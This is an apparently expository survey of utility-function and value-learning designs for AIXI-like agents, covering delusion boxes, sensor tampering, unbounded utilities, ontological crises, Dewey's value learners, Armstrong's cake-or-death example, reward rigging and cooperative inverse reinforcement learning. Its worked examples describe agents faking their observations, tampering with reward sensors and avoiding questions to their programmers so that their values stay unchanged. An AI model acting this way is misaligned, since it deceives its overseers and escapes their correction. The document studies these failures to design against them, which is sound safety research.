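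In Hutter's formula, the sum of rewards is outside the sum over programs. Moving it inside changes nothing, because all the programs in that sum produce the same rewards. Mennen then replaced the sum of rewards with $u(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$, the utility of what happens in program $q$ when the agent takes actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$. A deterministic program and a list of actions together determine everything in the simulated world, including what the agent never observes. Mennen later added a note that Hay had presented a similar formula in 2005.

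Suppose a robot has one cycle left in a greenhouse with a broken lamp. It can repair the lamp or hold a photograph of a lit lamp in front of its camera. Only two programs fit its experience, each with a weight of 1/8.

| Program | After a repair | After the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| F | lamp lit, picture bright | lamp dark, picture bright |
| G | lamp dark, picture dark | lamp dark, picture bright |

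If the robot receives a reward of 1 for a bright picture, repairing the lamp scores 1/8, because only F predicts that the repair will work. Holding up the photograph scores 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, so the robot does that instead. Under Mennen's rule, with a utility of 1 if the lamp is lit and 0 if it is dark, repairing the lamp still scores 1/8 but holding up the photograph scores 0, so the robot repairs the lamp.

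Heinisch's version can get this right too if the designers give the photograph a utility of 0 whatever the picture shows. But suppose the robot can also point its camera at a lit lamp in the greenhouse next door. Unless the designers thought of that as well, it scores 1/4.

### Reading the state out of a program

The table lists the lamp's state, but a real environment program is a string of bits, and its memory is unlabeled. One program might store a 1 for a lit lamp and another a 0. A third might track atoms, some of which make up the lamp, and a fourth might produce the right pictures without representing a lamp at all. The designers have to write a function $u$ that finds the lamp in all of them.

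We can add a program H of the fourth kind, with a weight of 1/4, which sends a bright picture if the robot holds up the photograph and a dark one otherwise. If $u$ scores programs without a recognizable lamp by the picture they send, H adds 1/4 to the score of the photograph and nothing to the score of the repair, so the robot deludes itself again. If $u$ gives such programs a utility of 0, the robot repairs the lamp. However, that default would also apply to a program with the correct physics in a form the designers hadn't anticipated. The most accurate program would then not affect the robot's choice, which would depend on less accurate programs that contain a recognizable lamp.

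Hibbard accepted a limit of this kind. In his method, designers write specifications that the agent matches against structures in the model it learns. These specifications are assumptions about the world, so the method fails in arbitrary environments, but he expected it to work for agents that people design for the physical world.

Heinisch argued that Mennen's rule prevents wireheading only if someone can specify which environments contain delusion boxes. Mennen answered that AIXI already considers both a program and an impostor program that sends the same observations while something else happens in the background. That is true, but it helps the agent only if $u$ assigns the right value to each program.

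Heinisch (2013), in *Save the Princess*, showed that the two kinds of utility function can express the same preferences. To turn Mennen's into a function of the history $h$, one averages it over the programs that fit the history:

$$u(h) = \frac{\sum_{q \text{ fits } h} u(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_{q \text{ fits } h} 2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

If F and G are the only programs, a bright picture after a repair fits F alone, so its utility is 1. A bright picture after the photograph fits both programs, and the lamp is dark in both, so its utility is 0. A robot using this function therefore repairs the lamp. Writing the function down directly would require working out in advance what every possible history implies about the lamp. The division also makes the function harder to compute. Even if an algorithm can approach Mennen's function steadily from below, it may have to revise its estimate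 both up and down to approach the averaged one. Heinisch tentatively preferred Mennen's form for this reason.

*Save the Princess* also contains a proof that an agent with a "well-specified" utility function doesn't choose to build a delusion box. The proof assumes that the designers have identified every environment in which a certain action builds the box, and have assigned a utility of 0 to taking it there. The agent then takes the action only if it does some good in the remaining environments. The result depends almost entirely on this assumption. The post's title refers to an example where the assumption doesn't hold. The designers assign high utility to histories that look like the rescue of a damsel in distress, and the agent rescues a princess in the video game Super Mario.

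Mennen had a reservation about this post, which states his rule for probabilistic hypotheses. If a hypothesis is a program, one can care about a region of the simulated computer's tape that the agent will never see, but a hypothesis that consists only of probabilities for observations has no such region. He would accept probabilistic hypotheses only if each one, together with the observations, determined everything that happens in the environment.

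These arguments depend on what counts as wireheading. Heinisch's *A Definition of Wireheading* (November 2012) defines it in terms of a gap between true utility and a substitute that the agent calculates from its model of reality. The agent can exploit the gap by altering either the stored function or the model. One commenter distinguished between agents that maximize a number in memory, which they can overwrite, agents that calculate utility from their observations or a world model, and agents that maximize a reward from outside.

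Stuart Armstrong later called Heinisch's definition too general in *Defining AI wireheading*. If the designers misread program F and take its code for "lit" to mean "dark", the robot leaves the lamp broken because it is maximizing the wrong thing, but it hasn't touched its camera. Armstrong regarded wireheading as one of many kinds of failure that come from maximizing a proxy, and he tied it to the system that measures what we care about. Hibbard (2013) pointed out in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent without a reward signal can have no exact counterpart to the rat pressing its lever.

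### When the utility function changes later

A physical agent's utility function is stored somewhere, and its programmers, an accident or the agent itself might change it. Heinisch imagined a screen that shows the current function and may show a different one in a later cycle. A commenter on her post suggested a two-move game in which the agent chooses A or B on each move, knowing that a program will change the payoffs between moves.

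| Moves | Original utility | Utility after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

An agent that expects to keep its original function plays A, aiming for 10. It then plays B because its function has changed, ending with −1 by the original function. An agent that judges everything by its final function deliberately plays A and then B to get 10. Heinisch rejected the first agent as inconsistent and the second because it would wirehead whenever it could. She preferred an agent that adds up each cycle's utility using the function displayed in that cycle, though she expected it to accept the Simpleton Gambit too if the promised bliss lasted long enough.

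Another commenter described a fourth agent, of the kind Everitt and colleagues later called realistic. It foresees that it will use the changed function to choose its second move, so it plays B first and ends with 1 instead of −1. Heinisch liked this agent but said it was no longer really AIXI.

### Utilities that grow too fast

Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the utilities are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the sum is 2. If the utilities are instead 2, 4, 8 and so on, every term equals 1 and the sum is infinite. De Blanc (2009) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* that the sum always diverges for an agent with a prior like AIXI's if the agent's utility is an unbounded computable function of its percepts.

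The largest number that a program of at most $n$ bits can print before it halts outgrows every computable function of $n$. If some computable function $f$ were an upper bound on it, a program could compute its own length $n$ and print $f(n)+1$, contradicting the bound.

For each of these record numbers $N$, a slightly longer environment program calculates $N$, searches for percepts with a utility of at least $N$, and sends them to the agent. The program's weight shrinks only as a computable function of its length, so infinitely many of the records are large enough to make the product of utility and weight exceed 1, and the sum of these products cannot converge.

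These programs ignore what the agent does, so every policy has the same problem. Expected utility is infinite or undefined for each policy if utility is unbounded only from above, and undefined if utility is also unbounded from below. Either way, the agent can't use it to choose between policies.

AIXI's expected utility converges because its rewards are bounded. Heinisch's version also converges if there are finitely many possible percepts and the agent looks finitely many cycles ahead, because it then averages over finitely many histories. Mennen's version is not guaranteed to converge under these conditions, because infinitely many programs can fit a single history. Suppose utility is the number of lit lamps in the world. For each of de Blanc's record numbers $N$, a short program can simulate a greenhouse with $N$ lit lamps behind the robot and send it the same picture as before. The sum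 then diverges even if the robot has only one cycle left. Mennen knew that unbounded utilities might not converge and assumed bounded ones throughout.

De Blanc listed four ways to avoid the problem. The first is to let utility depend on something other than percepts. His theorem then no longer applies, although the problem can return, as in the lamp example. Utility could also be uncomputable, or the agent could consider fewer environments. He thought bounding the utility function might be simplest, since it guarantees convergence, but this changes the agent's preferences. If the utility of $N$ lit lamps is $N/(N+1)$, going from a thousand lamps to a million adds less than 0.001, so the agent would refuse a 1% risk of losing all thousand lamps to get the million.

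Heinisch considered allowing infinite utilities with a larger number system that contains infinite and infinitely small quantities. She had recently met someone who argued that his ideal utility function assigned minus infinity to every moment he was not alive.

### Best policies and missing probability

An agent that lives forever may have no best policy, even if its utility function is bounded. In Mennen's example, an agent can press a button once. Pressing it at step $n$ gives a utility of $1 - 1/n$, and never pressing it gives 0. Waiting one more step is always better, so an agent that looks for the best action at each step waits forever and gets 0.

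Mennen excluded such cases by requiring continuity, which means that two futures that agree for long enough must have close utilities. The button violates this because pressing it at step one million has a utility of almost 1, but the actions up to then are the same as never pressing it. Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a nearly identical example and proves that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function over histories. Because their agent has finitely many actions and percepts, any such function is bounded, so de Blanc's sums can't diverge.

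Wyeth and Hutter also address programs that stop sending percepts. A reward maximizer can add up the rewards it received before the end, but a general utility function needs a complete history to evaluate. If the probability lost to these programs represents the chance of death, the designers have to assign utilities to histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this interpretation and suggest that the lost probability may instead represent ignorance about how the history continues.

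They formalize ignorance with the Choquet integral, an average for probabilities that don't add up to one. In this case it equals the lowest expected utility among all ordinary distributions $p$ that give every event at least the probability that the semimeasure $\nu$ gives it:

$$\oint u\,d\nu = \min_{p\,\geq\,\nu}\int u\,dp$$

The missing probability is assigned to the worst possible continuation. Suppose that after some history, a utility of 0.8 has probability 0.5, a utility of 0.4 has probability 0.2, and the remaining probability of 0.3 is missing. If the worst continuation has a utility of 0.1, the result is 0.4 + 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.51. If the missing probability instead represents death, and the designers give death a utility of 0.6, the result is 0.4 + 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.66.

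The two readings can lead an agent to act differently. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call perilous, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$.

| Policy | Value if the missing probability means death | Value if it means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
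| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

For an agent that always takes action 2, the reward in cycle $t$ arrives with probability $2^{-t}$. Under the death reading, the agent's value is the sum of $2 \times 4^{-t}$ over all cycles, or 2/3. Rewards in this environment are always 1 or 2, so under the ignorance reading the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 in every cycle. The agent can then expect at least 1 per cycle, and action 2 becomes the better choice. If 0 is a possible reward and none is negative, the two readings agree, and the Choquet integral gives the recursive value that AIXI theorists already use.

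The ignorance reading has a technical advantage. If an algorithm can approach a continuous utility function from below, an algorithm can also approach the best achievable value from below. Under the death reading, this can fail when rewards may be negative. Wyeth and Hutter say that their result doesn't directly improve the known approximations to AIXI, and that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

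### When the model of the world changes

Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions take histories as their input, so someone who cares about a lamp still has to work out what each history implies about the lamp. A utility function over states of the world avoids that step but depends on how one describes the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) discussed an agent whose programmers know classical physics and tell it to keep a region at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal no longer has a definite meaning. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists.

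His solution was to translate the new model's states into the old one's. Each model has a finite number of hidden states, a matrix $T^x$ of the probabilities of moving between them after action $x$, and a matrix $A$ of the probabilities of each observation. One map, $\phi$, turns a state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old. A second, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse, goes the other way. With the old model marked 0 and the new one marked 1, he looked for maps that make

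$$\phi^{-1}\,T_0^x\,\phi \approx T_1^x \quad\text{and}\quad A_0\,\phi \approx A_1,$$

along with the same conditions in the other direction. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting there and translating back should give almost the same answer as predicting in the new model. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it translates into.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, then discovers that it has five. A search program adjusted the maps step by step from random starting points, and the best of ten runs matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one. The new middle cell corresponded to the two inner cells of the old corridor with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right-hand end received a utility of 1 and the other cells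 0, as hoped. If the goal had been the second cell from the left, that cell would have kept a utility of 1, and the new middle cell would have received about a half.

The corridor is an easy test because the agent can see when it is at the right-hand end, so a utility function over observations would still have worked after the change, without any translation. A goal like the greenhouse lamp would be a harder test, because the lamp can be dark while the picture is bright. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and said it required too much computation for large models, and he hoped that others would improve on it. He also suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their understanding of the world changes.

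AIXI would need such a translation from the start, since each of its infinitely many programs may describe the world differently. A commenter on *Save the Princess* pointed out that Heinisch's proposal assumes a utility function that already covers every computable ontology. The commenter agreed that this would work if AIXI's assumptions were literally true, with an unlimited computer outside a computable world. Bounding the utility function makes expected utility converge, but no one has solved how to write a function that identifies the same thing in every program.

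Even a function that did so might not be enough for an agent inside its world. AIXI's programs can only approximate a world that contains AIXI, so AIXI would apply its utility function to approximations. As the commenter pointed out, experience favors the approximations that best predict observations, whether or not they get utilities right. A program could predict every picture from the robot's camera and still be wrong about how many lamps are lit behind the robot.

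## Replacing reward maximizers with value learners

Mennen's and Heinisch's designs both required a complete utility function before the agent was turned on. If the designers get the function wrong, the agent will pursue the wrong thing and has no reason to accept a correction. Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that starts out uncertain about which utility function is right and learns from experience. *Superintelligence 21*, a LessWrong reading guide, compares this to wanting to help a friend without knowing what she needs, so you act on your best guess while you find out more about her.

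### The argument against reward

Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) starts from I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which very intelligent machines repeatedly improve themselves. How people fare afterwards would depend on the machines' goals. Dewey argues that any agent built with reinforcement learning in the real world would aim to maximize expected reward. People have other goals, so an advanced AI built this way will often pursue goals that conflict with theirs.

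The conflict gets worse as the agent becomes more capable. While an agent can earn reward only by doing what people want, the same actions serve its goal and theirs. This stops being true once it can get the reward in some other way, as the parcel robot did with its battery. The most doubtful step in the argument is the claim that the agent's goal is reward, which is true of AIXI by definition but may not be true of a limited learner.

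Dewey changed the emphasis of the paper before publishing it. Tyler (2011) posted the abstract of a draft in April 2011, in a Usenet thread also titled *Learning What to Value*. According to that abstract, the draft examined several designs based on AIXI and concluded that the conditions on value learners were "in some ways less demanding" than those on the others. Curt Welch complained in reply that the draft was entirely about reinforcement learning but never used the term. Its argument that reward maximizers behave badly was in an appendix. The published abstract begins with the case against reinforcement learning. It also makes the stronger claim that value learners can learn and maximize any initially unknown utility function if the designers tell them what counts as evidence about it.

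### Three choice rules

Let $h$ be a complete history of actions and observations up to the last cycle $m$, and $h_{<k}$ the part that has already happened before cycle $k$. $P(h \mid h_{<k}a)$ is the probability that the history will turn out to be $h$ if the agent now takes action $a$. With small changes of notation, the reward maximizer chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid h_{<k}a)\,[r_k + \cdots + r_m].$$

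The observation-utility maximizer, like Heinisch's later agent, has a fixed utility function $U$ over the whole history in place of the rewards:

$$a_k = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid h_{<k}a)\,U(h).$$

The value learner has a pool of possible utility functions. $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right one, given everything that happens in $h$:

$$a_k = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid h_{<k}a)\sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h).$$

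When $U$ replaces the rewards, no outside signal defines success, and the agent judges every history by its current utility function. But the designers have to write $U$ in advance. With a value learner, they instead have to supply the pool of candidate utility functions and the rule $P(U \mid h)$ for weighting them.

### The sandwich drone

*Value learners & wireheading*, a LessWrong post about Dewey's rule, describes a drone that has to bring you a sandwich but doesn't know whether you are at home or at work. Suppose the drone has two candidate utility functions, each with probability 1/2. One gives 1 for a sandwich delivered to your home, and the other gives 1 for a sandwich delivered to your workplace. The drone can first check whether your car is in the drive, which lowers utility by 0.1 under either function. The car is there 80% of the time if the home function is correct and 20% of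 the time if the work function is correct.

If the drone sees the car, the probability of "home" rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8.$$

Delivering to your home is then worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and delivering to your workplace is worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If the car is missing, the two values swap. Looking first is therefore worth 0.7, while flying straight to either place is worth 0.5, so the drone looks first.

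This works only because $P(U \mid h)$ depends on the future history. If the drone judged its plans by its present equal weighting of the two utility functions, a delivery to either place would be worth 0.5 whatever it had seen. Looking first would reduce that to 0.4, so the drone wouldn't look.

*Value learners & wireheading* points out that the third rule is a special case of the second. One can define a single function

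$$U^*(h) = \sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h),$$

and an observation-utility maximizer with this function acts exactly like the value learner. In the example, $U^*$ is 0.7 for seeing the car and delivering to your home. The value learner therefore cannot do anything that the older design couldn't. It only gives designers another way to write the function, which helps if they find it easier to describe evidence about your wishes than the wishes themselves.

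### Replies to the draft

Tim Tyler praised the draft on LessWrong but doubted that utility functions would prevent wireheading. He asked how to tell a system to maximize temperature rather than a proxy for temperature or its own perception of it. This objection applies to a utility function over observations, since the agent can fake them. He also thought that learning a utility function brought back some of the problems of learning from reward.

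Tyler also criticized Dewey's claim that reward maximizers have a characteristic bad behaviour. He argued that designers could train a reinforcement learner based on Solomonoff induction to do almost anything that wasn't self-destructive. Before turning it on, they would give it false memories of being rewarded for the desired response to every possible input up to some length. But the designers would already have to know the right response to each of those inputs, and they would have no assurance about what the agent would do with inputs the memories didn't cover.

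The draft itself proves that any agent can be written as an observation-utility maximizer. The proof gives a history a utility of 1 if the agent would take every action in it, and 0 otherwise. Tyler welcomed the result as an answer to people who say that utility functions can't describe humans. The result also means that knowing an agent is an observation-utility maximizer doesn't help predict how it behaves, including whether it wireheads.

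Bill Hibbard objected that the equivalence also holds in the other direction, because one can define the final reward as whatever utility the agent expects. Dewey answered that rewards in Hutter's framework come from the environment, so one cannot define them to equal something. He was right about the relevant distinction, because connecting a battery to the reward wire would not change a final reward defined as $U(h)$, while a reward that arrives along the wire need not equal $U(h)$.

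Welch argued that any real machine must calculate its utility in hardware, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent will discover that it can alter that hardware. Dewey accepted that the agent might be able to do this but saw no motive for it, since the agent would judge the altered future by its present utility function. That answers the worry about the agent changing a number in memory, but not Tyler's worry about observations. Dewey told Tyler that his account of wireheading was clearly unconvincing and needed work.

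Another reader complained that an agent like AIXI could still wreck its own hardware without realising it. A later version of the paper introduced the idea of an "agent implementation" to deal with this, but the reader couldn't tell whether it worked because Dewey had left the probability function undefined.

### What counts as evidence about values

Dewey's promise depends on $P(U \mid h)$, and the history doesn't determine what that rule should be. Two designers could give their drones the same camera and the same pool of utility functions, yet one drone could treat your car as a sign of where you want your lunch while the other ignores it. Neither drone could learn from its observations that its rule was wrong, because it would use that rule to interpret them.

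A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) imagines training a learner on examples of happy, smiling people labelled as high-value events. Happiness and smiles always occur together in the examples, so the labels cannot show which of them the designers meant. A person's actions are also ambiguous evidence of what they value unless one knows what they believed. For example, someone who walks to a closed café wanted coffee and thought the café was open.

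Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* surveys open problems in learning values from labelled examples and modelling an operator's preferences, but offers no theorem. Its phrase "learn what to value" echoes Dewey's title, and later writers credit the value learning problem to both men. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents the paper as the last of six setting out the institute's research agenda.

Designers could try to have the agent learn the rule as well, but it would then need another rule for what counts as evidence about rules. Arbital's *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved* reports that nobody has proposed a workable version of this, even in principle. It adds that nobody has a realistic way to identify any goal in a world model flexible enough to describe the material universe, except by waiting until the AI has such a model, inspecting it, and writing the goal by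 hand.

### Steering the evidence

Suppose your home is close to the sandwich shop and flying to your workplace subtracts 0.3 from the drone's utility. Looking for the car is now worth 0.55, the average of 0.7 and 0.4. The drone could instead hold a photograph of your car in front of its camera, which subtracts the same 0.1 as looking. If its rule is only that a picture of the car makes "home" 80% likely, the photograph guarantees that belief, and flying to your home is then worth 0.7. The drone therefore chooses the photograph over finding out where you are.

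A better rule would take into account that the drone put the photograph there. The picture would then leave "home" at 1/2, and the trick would be worth 0.4. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, Dewey mentions that an agent cannot deliberately make one of the functions more probable if its probabilities are well behaved. They are well behaved if, for any action $a$ after any history so far,

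$$\sum_o P(o \mid h_{<k}a)\,P(U \mid h_{<k}ao) = P(U \mid h_{<k}).$$

Looking honestly satisfies this condition, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The photograph violates it under the first rule, because the drone can predict that its belief will rise from 0.5 to 0.8.

The post also suggests a test for any design in which people supply the evidence. The designer imagines that the AI has a magic button that rewrites human brains, and asks whether pressing it has positive expected utility. If it does, the design is unsafe, even if the AI's only job is to pick out the 9s in a set of handwritten digits.

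The post's author was also frustrated that Dewey's rule works badly with approximations. A practical agent can only look a limited number of steps ahead. A hedonist who always cares only about the next three years might take out a loan due after that. Two years later, they would worry about repaying it, which would spoil the third year of the original plan. The hedonist would therefore like to stop their future self from looking so far ahead. An agent that always looks $N$ steps ahead has the same reason to make its successor look only $N-1$.

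### Cake or death

Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) cites Dewey's proposal and sets out conditions under which an agent has no reason to manipulate what it learns. His example is an agent that doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and gives each a probability of 1/2. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmer which is right before it acts.

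If the agent judges its future by its present values, one cake is worth 1/2 and three deaths are worth 3/2. Asking leads to one or the other with equal probability, so it is worth 1 on average. Not asking leads to three deaths, worth 3/2, so the agent doesn't ask. If it judges each outcome by the values it will have after hearing the answer, asking is worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 3 = 2, and it asks.

Now suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1. As long as the agent doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split, and it can cause three deaths, worth 1.5. It therefore avoids asking.

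| How the agent judges outcomes | Asking | Not asking |
|---|---|---|
| By its present values | 1 | 1.5 |
| By its future values, with either answer equally likely | 2 | 1.5 |
| By its future values, knowing the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

Armstrong removes the last problem with a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. It requires that no action change the expected probability of $C(u)$, the claim that $u$ is the correct utility function. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must already value only cake, so it gains nothing by not asking.

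This condition alone is too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and only one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is which. If it expects to hear that the right choice is whichever is harder, it will end up with 1 instead of an expected 1.5. It would rather not hear this, although neither "cake" nor "death" becomes more probable on average. Armstrong therefore requires, for every fact $f$, every function $u$ and every action $a$,

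$$E\bigl[P(C(u) \mid f, a)\bigr] = P(C(u) \mid f).$$

He believed this condition was new, but he did not know how to build an agent that satisfies it, and he suspected that it might be too strong to be useful. He also criticized Dewey for conflating worlds that the agent can't tell apart, which can hide the difference between a probability that depends on the world and one that depends only on the evidence.

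His alternative compensates the agent for changes to its values. Suppose it currently maximizes $u$, and a signal tells it to maximize $v$ instead. The signal passes through a device that has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. When it gets through, the agent's utility becomes

$$v - E(v \mid \text{changed}) + E(u \mid \text{blocked}),$$

plus a constant from earlier changes. If the agent expected 6 from keeping $u$ and now expects 2 from $v$, its expected utility after the change is 2 − 2 + 6 = 6. Armstrong proved that such an agent maximizes $u$ before the change and $v$ afterwards, and gains nothing by causing or preventing it. The agent is indifferent, however, so it has no wish to learn better values. It would also give up everything it will care about later for a tiny gain by its present standard.

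### Value reinforcement learning

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) builds directly on Dewey and Armstrong. Its agent still receives a reward signal but uses it only as evidence about the right utility function. A person with utility function $u$ observes the world's state $s$ and sends the reward $u(s)$, which the agent's sensor may distort.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that its sensor will show reward $r$ in state $s$, including any tampering. $C(u)$ is its prior over utility functions, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the total weight of the functions that give $s$ a utility of $r$, so it predicts what an honest signal would show. To value an action $a$, the agent averages over the states it might lead to, the rewards its sensor might then show, and the utility functions that would fit those rewards:

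$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\sum_{r} B(r \mid s)\sum_{u} u(s)\,C(u \mid s,r).$$

Switching to value learning does not by itself change the agent's choices. When the sensor shows $r$ in state $s$, only utility functions with $u(s) = r$ remain possible, so the agent concludes that the state is worth exactly $r$. Everitt and Hutter show that the unconstrained agent assigns each action the same value that an ordinary reward maximizer would assign it.

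They therefore allow only consistency-preserving actions, those for which $B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$ for every reward and every state that the action might lead to. The expected change in the agent's beliefs about $u$ is then zero, and the value reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The observed reward has disappeared from the formula, so the agent has no incentive to fake it.

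In the chess example, an agent can keep the game neutral or lose it. One utility function, with weight 2/3, values a loss at −1, and another, with weight 1/3, values it at +1. Both value a neutral game at 0. The unconstrained agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to show 1. It takes this reading as proof that the second function is correct, and so values the loss at 1. The constrained agent cannot do this, because it expects the rigged sensor to show 1 with certainty, while an unaltered sensor would show 1 after a loss with a probability of only 1/3. It values a loss at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it keeps the game neutral.

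Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states, some of which distorted the reward. The reward maximizer always chose a state where the sensor showed the maximum reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent could only choose actions that led to states that did not distort the reward.

The designers don't have to list which actions count as tampering, which is a clear advantage over earlier proposals, but they must find a prior $C$ that agrees with $B$ whenever the sensor is accurate. If the number of utility functions is limited, they could work out such a prior from a few situations they are sure involve no tampering. If one of those functions values whatever the sensor shows, the agent may still value tampering for its own sake. The theorem also covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer interactions for future work.

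### Rigging and influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) treats learning and acting over a whole history. Its learning process $\rho$ gives each reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ after a complete history $h$, much as Dewey's $P(U \mid h)$ does for utility functions. The paper doesn't cite Dewey, but it builds on later work by Everitt and Hutter, and Armstrong had cited Dewey in 2015.

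They call a process uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines which reward function is right, and the agent only finds out which environment it is in. There must then be a rule $\eta$ that gives probabilities to reward functions in each environment $\mu$, such that

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h, \xi),$$

where $\xi$ is the agent's prior over environments. A process is unriggable if the average reward function that the agent expects to learn is the same whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

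Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Whether this counts as learning depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| The child's belief | The process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin flip | Unriggable, but influenceable |
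| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

With separate coin flips, the choice of parent doesn't affect the odds of either answer. But suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If asking either parent revealed a fact about the world, "banker" and "doctor" would both have to be right in that same world. So the child's choice of whom to ask must help decide which career is right.

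An agent can exploit this even if it can't change the odds. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory stays at 1/2, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the reward anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

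Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process with the same expected reward functions, given a large enough set of environments. An optimal agent behaves identically under both. But the reward functions may be odd. In one suitable construction for the coin-flip case, if both parents would answer "banker", the correct reward function is 3/2 of the banker's minus 1/2 of the doctor's. So an uninfluenceable process does not guarantee that the agent is learning what anyone wants.

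Riggable processes are worse. If being a banker gives a reward of 10 and being a doctor gives 1, a child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" will ask the mother. The child will ask her even if doing so reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions, because 9 is more than 1, although asking the father would be better under either function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when its reward functions can be relabelled so that the optimal policy is certain to do worse than some other policy under every one of them.

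They tested this in a small grid where a simulated robot can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step subtracts 0.1. They compared an ordinary agent with one that treats the answer the mother would give as correct, whether or not it asks her, and they scored both agents by that answer.

| What the agents know | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate | Its true reward | Reward of the other agent |
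|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is a coin flip | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the middle row, the ordinary agent avoids the question for the same reason as the agent in Cake or Death.

The better agent illustrates a general remedy. For any learning process, one can define the right reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following some fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to maximize whatever people would have written in an envelope if they had never turned it on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that message about what people would have written. *Value learners & wireheading*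 suggests a similar approach, in which the agent predicts changes to its values with a model that leaves out its own influence on them.

Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable, so designers who want an unriggable one must settle a great deal in advance. For example, they would have to define "asking" and "parent", which raises again the difficulty of finding a lamp in an environment program.

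### Learning as a game with two players

In all these proposals, the person is a source of evidence, whereas *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the person a second player. That work grew separately out of inverse reinforcement learning, an older method of inferring people's reward functions from their behaviour.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) defines the game as a tuple $\langle S, \{A_H, A_R\}, T, \{\Theta, r\}, P_0, \gamma\rangle$. $S$ is the set of world states, and $A_H$ and $A_R$ are the actions available to the human and the robot. $T$ gives the probability of the next state after both have acted. $\Theta$ is the set of possible objectives, and only the human knows the actual objective, $\theta$. Both players receive the same reward, $r(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$. $P_0$ gives the probabilities of the initial state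 and the objective, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards.

Since both players earn the same reward, the human has a reason to teach. A gardener working alone might plant everything in the nearest bed. With a robot watching, she might plant one flower in each bed to show it that she wants flowers in both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the pair can earn less reward when the human acts as if alone than when she teaches. They also show that finding the best joint plan reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard problem for a single agent that cannot observe everything.

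That reduction made larger games impractical, because the number of actions to consider grew exponentially with the number of possible objectives. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) showed how to remove an exponential factor by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. The method also drops the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

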